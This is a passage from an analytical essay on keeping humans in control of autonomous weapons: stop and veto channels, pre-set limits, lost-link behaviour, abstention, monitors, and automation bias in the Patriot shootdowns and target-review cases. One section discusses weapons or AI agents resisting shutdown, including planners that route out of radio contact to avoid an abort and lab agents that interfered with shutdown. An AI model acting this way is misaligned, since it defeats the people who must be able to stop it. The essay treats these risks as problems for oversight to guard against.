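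The calculation is different for approval, because a lost message now prevents an attack. Suppose the same operator refuses 48% of wrong attacks (0.6 × 0.8) and approves the other 52%. The approvals arrive in time and take effect in 89% of cases (0.9 × 0.99), so 46% of the wrong attacks go ahead and 54% do not. A veto prevents 43%, so approval is only modestly better, and part of the gain comes from approvals that failed to get through. The greater advantage of approval is still that the weapon does not fire when the operator is absent or the link is down.

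### Seconds per decision

The time available is the distance to the target divided by the weapon's speed. A drone at 150 km/h covers about 42 metres per second, so if it locks on to a target 500 metres away, the operator has 12 seconds. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2* lists a sprint speed of 185 km/h for that larger munition, which would leave just under 10 seconds.

Suppose that ten drones lock on at once and that one operator needs five seconds to review each attack. The operator finishes the second review after 10 seconds and would finish the third after 15, which is too late. Under a veto, the other eight attacks go ahead without review, whereas under approval those drones hold their fire. If one of the ten attacks is wrong and the operator picks two at random, the chance of reviewing the wrong one is 20%. Combined with the 43% from above, this lowers the chance of averting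 it under a veto to about 9%.

If the drones also need the abort signal two seconds before impact, the operator has 10 seconds instead of 12. The second review then ends at the deadline, leaving no time to send the command. The force could assign more operators or have the drones lock on from further away. One person reviewing all ten attacks would need 50 seconds, so the drones would have to lock on more than two kilometres out.

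*Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a 2026 JURIST commentary, cites legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund's survey of the duties that others have proposed. Some proposals require an ability to cancel or suspend attacks, some require "sufficient time" to intervene, and others require that intervention be possible at any point. A diving munition cannot meet a literal reading of the last standard in its final two seconds. The "sufficient time" standard is easier to apply, provided that the rule takes into account how many attacks one person supervises.

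Some military researchers would give up human control of each action. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the idea of control becomes limiting as robots grow more autonomous and people's role shifts towards command. They draw on mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves local decisions to subordinates. This would ease the workload of the operator with ten drones, but it would remove the check on each target that a veto is meant to provide. People would again make most of their decisions before launch, as they do with the Harpy.

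### What the operator needs to see

The operator's screen and controls affect the first three factors in the product. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three properties that an interface should support. *Observability* means that the operator can monitor the state of the weapon, and *predictability* means that the operator understands how it behaves. *Directability* means that the operator can influence the weapon, and it is the only one of the three that a stop button provides on its own.

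Puscas also divides situation awareness into the standard three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A box labelled "tank" helps with perception. To understand the scene, the operator may need the picture itself, which might show the crew standing outside with their hands up. Projection matters most for an abort, because the command takes effect after the moment shown on the screen. If the video arrives one second late, a drone at 150 km/h is 42 metres closer to the target than it appears. A countdown to the last moment when an abort would still work would help the operator more than a countdown to impact.

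Bad displays have contributed to mistaken attacks. In 1988 the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Puscas, a confusing display led the crew to think the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and their confidence in the Aegis combat system discouraged them from questioning the aircraft's identification.

The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, with traceable feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Puscas warns against reading this as a demand for simplicity. Many of the specialists whose work she reviews think a simple screen only hides a complex system from its user. This warning is fair for learned classifiers, because a clear label does not show whether the model relied on the vehicle or on the ground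 around it.

The Department of Defense recommends putting the stop control in the same place on different systems, so that operators do not have to search for it, and requiring two actions in a fixed order, so that nobody triggers it by accident. The second action takes extra time, so the interface has to make the sequence quick. The operator should also receive confirmation that the attack has been cancelled. Without it, the operator cannot tell whether to try again or warn the people near the target.

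### Keeping the enemy off the stop channel

An enemy may be able to exploit the radio channel that lets an operator stop a weapon. If the weapon accepts any correctly formatted stop command, an opponent who learns the format can stop a whole attack. The danger is greater if the channel also carries steering or targeting commands. In one Department of Defense example, an intruder takes over an unmanned vessel and steers it into its own host ship.

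Authentication lets the weapon verify who sent a command. In a common method, the control station and the weapon share a secret key. The station uses the key to compute a short code from each message, and the weapon repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An enemy without the key cannot produce a valid code, but could record a genuine command and send it again later. Each message therefore includes a counter or a time, so that the weapon can reject old messages. The Department of Defense says a weapon should also report invalid commands and take commands from only one authorized controller at a time.

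Authentication can also block the rightful operator. A damaged message or a mismatched key can make the weapon reject a genuine stop command, which lowers the third factor in the product. Designers can reduce this conflict between blocking forged commands and accepting genuine ones by adding a separate channel that can stop the weapon but cannot retarget it. A forged message on that channel could waste a munition but could not redirect it at another target, so designers could loosen the channel's checks to let more genuine stop commands through.

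For test ranges and training, the Department of Defense suggests considering whether several people should be able to order a ceasefire. If two observers each have an independent 60% chance of noticing an error, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. But every extra control station is another device that an enemy could capture. Authenticating commands does not prevent jamming, which blocks genuine and false commands alike. AeroVironment advertises the Switchblade 600's encrypted positioning and secure data link as resistant to jamming, but gives no failure rate.

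### Could a weapon resist being stopped?

The last factor in the product is the chance that the weapon obeys. Hardware faults and software errors can both lower it. Colijn and Podar add the "stop button problem", in which an AI system resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its mission. In their hypothetical scenario, commanders try to recall a unit ordered to defend "at all costs", and it ignores them. They give no example of a real weapon behaving this way.

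A classifier could not evade a stop command by itself, because it only turns a picture into scores and has no goal that the command could frustrate. A planning system, however, compares possible courses of action and picks the one with the highest expected score. If the score counts only destroyed targets, a route behind a hill, where no stop command can arrive, may score higher than an open one. This does not require any fear of being switched off. In laboratory tests, some recent AI agents have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

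The off-switch game, a mathematical model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives a condition under which a machine does better by deferring to a person. The machine is supposed to maximize *U*, the value of an action to the person, but is unsure what *U* is. It can act at once, which is worth E[*U*] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also propose the action and let the person decide. If π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives when

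E[π(*U*) × *U*] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

A person who always allows good actions and stops bad ones meets this condition every time, but a fallible person may not. Suppose that hitting a lawful target is worth 1, hitting a wrong one is worth −9, and the machine is 95% sure of its target. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. If the operator stops 43% of wrong attacks, deferring to the operator is better only if they stop fewer than about 20% of the right ones. If the machine is 99.9% sure, that limit falls to 0.4%.

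The result holds only if the machine's uncertainty is accurate. Learned classifiers can be overconfident, and a planner that receives a score of 0.999 where 0.95 would be correct will give too little weight to the operator's judgement. The result also fails if designers give the planner a fixed score to maximize, such as the number of tanks destroyed, because the planner then has no uncertainty about its objective and a stop command can only lower the score.

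It would be unwise to rely on the AI planner's incentives. The Department of Defense calls it "completely unknown" whether designers can make a machine fully autonomous and still keep its goals from diverging from those of its users. It recommends, "if appropriate and feasible", an abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command pathway, so that the operator can bypass the AI. A separate abort function still has to receive the command, so designers would also need to keep the planner from choosing routes that take the weapon out of radio contact.

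## Limits and automatic stops when the operator cannot intervene

Once a weapon is out of radio contact, nobody can veto or abort its attack, and only the rules its crew loaded before launch can stop it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the ICRC, lists what such rules can restrict: the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the weapon's effects. It also lists fail-safe mechanisms, which make the weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set place if it malfunctions or exceeds its time or area limits.

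### Limits set before launch

An area limit is a boundary drawn on a map. The weapon estimates its position, usually from satellite signals and its own motion sensors, and stops attacking if the estimate falls outside the boundary. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals can make a drone five kilometres outside the boundary calculate a position inside it. Jamming removes the satellite signals and leaves only the motion sensors, whose errors build up. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. A careful designer therefore makes the weapon stop some way inside the boundary, by a margin that grows during the flight.

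The fence must apply to the target as well as the drone. Otherwise, a drone just inside the boundary can detect a vehicle 300 metres beyond it and dive. To prevent this, the software has to estimate the vehicle's position from the camera's angle and the drone's height, which adds another source of error. The no-strike lists that Boulanin and colleagues mention, with schools and hospitals marked in advance, depend on the same kind of position estimate.

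A time limit needs only a clock that starts at launch. Even cheap quartz clocks drift by only a fraction of a second per hour, which hardly matters. It would be worse if the timer restarted from zero after a power interruption, or took its time from satellite signals that the enemy was falsifying. A sound clock is a useful backup to the fence. In still air, a drone that flies at 150 km/h for ten minutes cannot end up more than 25 kilometres from its launch point, however wrong its navigation is. The limit also leaves less time for the area to change after the crew last checked it.

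A limit on target types is the weakest of the four because it relies on the classifier. The software withholds the attack unless the classifier's label is on a permitted list, so a tractor mislabelled as a permitted "tank" passes the check. Crews can reduce the danger by permitting only types that civilians do not use. Boulanin and colleagues are particularly worried about target profiles that cover vehicles used by both soldiers and civilians, unless someone has reliably kept the civilian ones out of the area.

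To limit the number of attacks, the weapon counts each firing and blocks any beyond a preset number. A munition that explodes on its target can attack only once. A group is harder to limit. If a crew permits three attacks but launches ten drones, the drones have to signal each attack to one another, and if jamming blocks the signals, all ten may attack. The crew can avoid this by launching only three. Even a correct count does not limit how many people each attack kills.

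### Responses to a lost link

A weapon can detect a lost link by monitoring a short message that the control station sends every second or so. Its software treats the link as lost after a set period without one. If that period is five seconds, a drone at 150 km/h travels about 210 metres before it reacts. A shorter period would make it react to more brief interruptions, such as a hill blocking the signal. The software cannot easily tell whether a hill, a jammer or the destruction of the control station caused the interruption.

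Designers can choose among six responses:

| Response | Military cost | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set place | A jammer can turn back the attack, and the flight home may reveal the crew's position | An armed munition may arrive among its own side |
| Loiter until the signal returns | The drone uses up its battery and is exposed to gunfire | The weapon still needs a rule for when the battery runs low |
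| Self-destruct | The force loses the munition | Fragments may hit people below |
| Disarm and come down | The force loses the munition, perhaps to the enemy | Explosives remain on the ground |
| Continue against the target already chosen | Low, if the software keeps track of the target | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Search for a new target | Low, unless the drone finds its own side | Nobody has checked the target |

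Designers can combine these behaviors, for example by having a drone loiter for thirty seconds and then disarm. Lawmakers also have an interest in the choice. International rules already require some mines to destroy or deactivate themselves, and the HALO Act has a clause on lost links.

With any of the first four responses, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. With the last two, jamming does not stop the attack, but the operator cannot stop it either once the link is lost. According to Tan, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link. The operator could not then use the wave-off that AeroVironment advertises.

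### Why jamming favours onboard guidance

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most of these drones need a continuous link to an operator and crash or drift off course without it, so both armies have a strong reason to let the drone finish an attack by itself. They also want to save labour, since one strike by a first-person-view drone can occupy three to six people.

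A fibre-optic cable also counters jamming, but its weight reduces the drone's range and the explosives it can carry. Terminal guidance needs no cable. The pilot manually flies the drone close to the target and marks it on the screen, and onboard software steers the rest of the way. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes this as the usual arrangement in Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI helps with recognition, tracking and navigation but typically does not find, select and engage targets independently. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. Tan writes that the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal and choose among the targets.

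Russia has put a simpler version on the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that initially cost about $300. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, and every mass-produced variant has basic AI functions. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that after the operator locks on to a moving, high-contrast object, the drone's software follows it and continues the attack even if the link fails. The software does not classify the object, so it has no label to compare with a list of permitted targets. If a truck it was following passed behind a bus, the drone could start following the bus, and no check would detect the switch.

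### The V2U and other drones that may choose targets

A weapon that can attack on its own has not necessarily been used that way. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still approve each attack. Some analysts believe the Turkish Kargu-2 did attack autonomously, against retreating fighters in Libya, but its manufacturer disputes this.

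The evidence is stronger for the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Tan says Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence published its details that June. Its small Nvidia computer reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. The V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. An operator could also take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card.

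CSIS reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. An operator could not have sent the later drones a veto or abort command. The missing modem alone does not prove that they chose their own targets, because a drone without one could also fly to fixed coordinates. CSIS also considers the drones' software and behaviour, and concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

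CSIS cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection, but V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so a human could have intervened. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, it is unclear what the drones have been trained to engage.

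On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose the exact target there, probably propane tanks. It hit a wall and exploded before reaching them. Ukrainian officials say they could examine the drone's terrain images and the code that revealed its intended types of target because its Nvidia module was unencrypted. The account depends heavily on those officials. Nvidia confirmed only that modules photographed in the debris of two such drones were its product.

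None of the four limits would have prevented these deaths, because the drone was in the area its operators had chosen and was searching for the objects they wanted it to hit. Limits can help prevent a weapon from doing what its operators do not intend, but they do not protect civilians from operators who intend to attack a petrol station.

The evidence of Ukrainian use is thinner. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a trial at the front in 2024. The trial used ten quadcopters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that the drones had no link or video feed and would kill everything they found in a particular area. He said his company had not repeated the trial. This account comes from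 one man with a commercial interest, and without a video feed it is hard to check what the drones attacked. Kramer separately reports that Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems, citing Mykhailo Fedorov, the recently ousted defence minister.

There is therefore good evidence that both sides use weapons that continue against a target a person chose, while the evidence for weapons that search for a new target comes from a few wrecks and interviews. That may soon change. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

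### Abstention

A weapon that searches alone could at least hold its fire when it has poor evidence. Engineers call this *abstention*: the model withholds a decision if its confidence is low or the input looks unfamiliar. A typical rule accepts the classifier's top label only if

highest score ≥ τ and unfamiliarity ≤ δ.

Here τ is the minimum confidence, and δ is the maximum distance allowed between the new input and the training data. Software usually measures that distance between lists of numbers that the network computes from each picture, because comparing pixels is a poor way to compare what the pictures show.

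The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold τ for calibrated scores in 1970. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of *c*, answering with a score of *s* has an expected penalty of 1 − *s*. The model should abstain when 1 − *s* > *c*, or *s* < 1 − *c*, so τ is 1 − *c*. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, τ is 0.9.

The weapon can refer an uncertain target to its operator while the communications link is working. If the link is down, it can only hold fire or keep searching, so the confidence test amounts to a stricter decision threshold.

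Abstention reduces errors at the price of *coverage*, the share of cases that the model decides. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong, and engineers then raise τ in steps. These invented figures show what might happen:

| Vehicles decided | Coverage | Wrong labels | Error among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 800 | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| 500 | 50% | 15 | 3% |
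| 200 | 20% | 10 | 5% |

The first step removes 60 mistakes with 200 abstentions, because most mistakes have low scores. By the last step the error rate is rising again, because ten of the mistakes, which might be good decoys, are among the most confident answers. Raising τ further would discard correct answers without removing those ten mistakes.

Confident mistakes are common because the scores compare only the categories the model was trained on. If the network's raw outputs are 8 for tank and 3 for tractor, its last layer turns them into a tank score of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993. A combine harvester is neither, but it could produce the same outputs if it looked slightly more like a tank than like a tractor. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a common type of network, moving far enough from the training data in almost any direction pushes the top score towards 1.

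The test for unfamiliarity is meant to catch such cases, but it predicted mistakes poorly in the radar experiments by Rainey and colleagues. A weapon using their method would have held fire on many correct identifications while letting more of the doubtful ones through.

Abstention is still useful for blurred pictures and half-hidden vehicles, where low confidence signals that the label may be wrong. It doesn't help when a tank's crew has just surrendered, because the picture is familiar and the software correctly labels the tank with high confidence.

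### A separate monitor with simple rules

Designers can add a second program, called a *monitor*, between the classifier's computer and the firing circuit. It passes on a command to fire only if a person has armed the weapon, the weapon is inside its permitted area, and it has not reached its limits on time or number of attacks. These checks do not involve recognising anything.

Four yes-or-no conditions make 16 combinations, only one of which permits firing, and a tester can try them all. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each usually with 256 possible levels. The number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits, so nobody can test a classifier on all of them.

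A proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do. Engineers can prove, for example, that a short program obeys the rule "Never pass on a command to fire after minute ten." A proof that a classifier recognizes tanks correctly would need an equally exact statement of which pictures show a tank, and nobody has one. The number of possible pictures is also an obstacle, though mathematicians often prove statements about infinitely many cases.

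The proof covers the monitor's logic but not the accuracy of the data it receives. If an enemy falsifies the position data, a correct monitor will permit an attack on the wrong town. The monitor therefore needs its own clock and source of position data. If two sources are each wrong on one flight in a hundred, and their faults are independent, both are wrong on only one in 10,000. If both use the same satellites, one transmitter can falsify both, so the second source adds little protection.

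The monitor also cannot check what the target is. If the classifier labels a school bus "tank" inside the permitted area at minute five, the bus meets all four conditions. The monitor limits the classifier's mistakes to a place and period that people accepted in advance, which is useful if they have good reason to expect no civilians there. Boulanin and colleagues recommend measures like exclusion zones at sea and barriers or warnings on land, but note that signs and fences did not adequately protect civilians from landmines.

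Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, argue that control at the planning stage is too permissive, especially where civilians are present. They treat loitering and learned decision-making as reasons to require more human control during the attack. Their criticism applies directly to a monitor, because all its rules are set before launch. The criticism is much stronger for a weapon used over a city than for one used over a closed stretch of sea, where ten minutes of autonomous searching may endanger only the enemy.

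### When stopping is dangerous

An automatic stop is safe only when it is safe for the weapon to do nothing, which is not the case for a warship under attack. If a Phalanx gun reached its time limit and stopped while two missiles were approaching, they could kill the crew. A limit on the number of attacks would be even easier to exploit, because an enemy could send cheap decoys until the gun reached the limit and then fire the real missile.

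Designers can answer much of this objection by giving different weapons different stops. A ship's gun could warn its crew well before a limit expires, finish any engagement in progress and then switch to manual control. It could also be allowed any number of attacks, but only on a very narrow range of target types, such as fast objects flying at the ship. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to choose each target by default, but they might accept human supervision with a veto for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, including Phalanx and Iron Dome.

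An exception for defence needs tight wording, since an army could say that a drone hunting artillery behind enemy lines protects its own troops. Soldiers crossing a field under the cover of such drones would be in danger if all the drones disarmed at once. But their commander already has to plan for losing drones to jamming, bad weather and empty batteries, and a time limit is easier to plan for because the commander knows when it will expire.

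## How well people use the override they are given

A veto or an abort works only if the operator notices the mistake and decides to act on it. The best-documented failures in combat involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system that destroyed two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Patriot applied rules written by engineers, not a learned classifier, and people had a chance to intervene both times.

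### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot missile system gives its crew most of the controls that campaigners ask for. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the crew must approve firing in semi-automatic mode, can only veto it in automatic mode, and can abort after launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

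On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this to the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and so were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The aircraft's transponder should have answered the battery's electronic challenge with a friendly code, but it had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, got no friendly reply and fired.

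They had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British inquiry says they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the difference.

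The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have looked reckless to a crew that believed a missile was about to hit their own radar. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

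Commanders then added a safeguard by leaving the Patriots in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley says they wanted a "second look" before each engagement. In April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, which the missile destroyed.

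Several people could have objected, but the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile. Extra observers help most when their errors are independent, and people who trust the same faulty radar picture tend to make the same error. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have ended the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

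The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken engagements amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, but also to 18% of the Patriots' eleven engagements. An operator who had watched thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely had good reason to trust the system in general, but much less reason to trust it when it identified a target as a missile.

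### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies with many friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also blamed the identification system's poor performance and the weak links between air-defence units.

Hawley led an investigation for the Army into how the crews had come to trust the machine so much. Earlier tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training did not cover this. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Its board of inquiry complained of "rote drills" and called the weapon too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot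 missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) looks at earlier causes, using the shootdowns as one of four cases to support a theory that flawed software development and procurement contribute to military accidents. This fits Hawley's findings, since designers, trainers and commanders had spent years encouraging the crews' misplaced trust.

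Hawley concludes more broadly that people are very bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works. The general who asked for his investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. He had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he was not a neutral judge of whether events had proved him right. But the British inquiry also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board called for more human control.

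### Experiments on automation bias

Two shootdowns cannot show how often operators miss errors. In an experiment, researchers can decide when the machine is wrong and count how many people follow it. Horowitz and Kahn did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

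Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it must have contradicted their first answer. If participants rarely changed their answer when the adviser agreed with them, they changed it in a little under half of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed.

This is evidence that the advice influenced people, but not necessarily that they were biased. In the practice rounds, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly one that the researchers describe as extensively tested. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got them all wrong.

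*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with higher imagined stakes. In the first, 135 people saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every picture marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave a random opinion, after which they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs.

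When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about whether to kill 61.9% of the time. Their first answers were 72.1% accurate. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than tossing a coin. These percentages are enough to work out roughly what happened in every 1,000 disagreements, assuming that first answers were as accurate in those cases as overall:

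| First answer | Kept it | Switched to the robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right (721) | 338 | 383 |
| Wrong (279) | 79 | 200 |

Participants who were right gave up their answer in 53% of cases and kept it in 47%. The earlier calculation of whether an override works used an invented 80% chance that an operator who had noticed an error would decide correctly. The corresponding figure here is 47%. Participants were not simply obeying, since they switched more often when they had been wrong. Those who kept their answer had also been more confident at the start, at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched.

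Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no detectable difference. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people trusted the most human-looking robot slightly more than the least human-looking one. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to reproduce military target identification. A drone operator can usually look at the target again, whereas these participants had only their memory of a picture shown for less than a second.

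*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports better results for future officers. In May 2025 the researchers gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the survey group 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice score and knowledge of AI gave rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the survey group.

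Factors other than military training could explain some of this difference. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the cadets may have differed from the public before their training. Cadets scored 77% in practice and the public comparison group 52%, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of such a large gap in skill. The comparison group also took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI, while the cadets took it three years later.

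The cadets are still the closest of these groups to a real weapon crew, but they were students taking a 12-minute survey, not a crew on night watch facing an apparent missile attack. Time pressure and poor visibility probably increase reliance on the machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which combined the two in varying degrees, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. The British inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, so training alone does not prevent mistakes.

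A better classifier may also make its operator less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 100 of 1,000 attacks and the operator stops half of those, leaving 50. An improved classifier is wrong in only ten, but the operator has come to expect it to be right and stops two, leaving eight. The improvement is still worth having, but anyone who assumed the operator would still stop half the errors would have expected only five.

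### Rejecting a machine that is right

Operators can also err by overruling correct advice, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. In one example from the table above, people who had been wrong rejected the robot's correction 28% of the time.

Kahn and colleagues report a higher figure, classifying 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice. They conclude that this mistake is much more common than following bad advice. But most of the cadets' 229 rejections were probably rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, and around 258 of those would have had correct advice.

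A rough correction is possible if we assume that the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were in practice. They then had about 60 chances to change a wrong answer to a right one on good advice, and took roughly half of them. They had about 200 chances to change a right answer to a wrong one on bad advice, and did so 20 times. On this estimate, they were good at resisting bad advice but still rejected a lot of good advice.

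Researchers cite the *USS Vincennes*' shooting down of an airliner as an example of both too much and too little trust in automation. Puscas blames it partly on the crew's confidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, but Kahn and colleagues say Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected this. Both accounts could be true if the crew generally trusted Aegis but misread or dismissed its information about that aircraft.

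Some military decision-makers say they distrust machines on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, compared robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions. Participants often objected that a computer does not understand morality, and none described following the robot blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers, because people may not know or admit how much an adviser influenced them.

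Organisations can overreact just as individuals can. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so the decision in effect took the Patriots out of the fight. The troops they were protecting were lucky that no more missiles came.

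### Review times in Gaza and Iran

Recent wars offer some evidence of how people review AI recommendations under pressure. It comes from decision-support tools that suggest targets, not autonomous weapons. But an officer who approves a name on a list has much the same task as an operator who approves a drone attack, and the officer usually has more time.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. His main sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army had accepted its output after a sample check suggested it was about 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

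If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking their sex would have caught only the women among them. An officer would have needed other information, such as who was using a phone, to discover that a man was a policeman or a militant's relative, and 20 seconds leaves little time to find it.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted.

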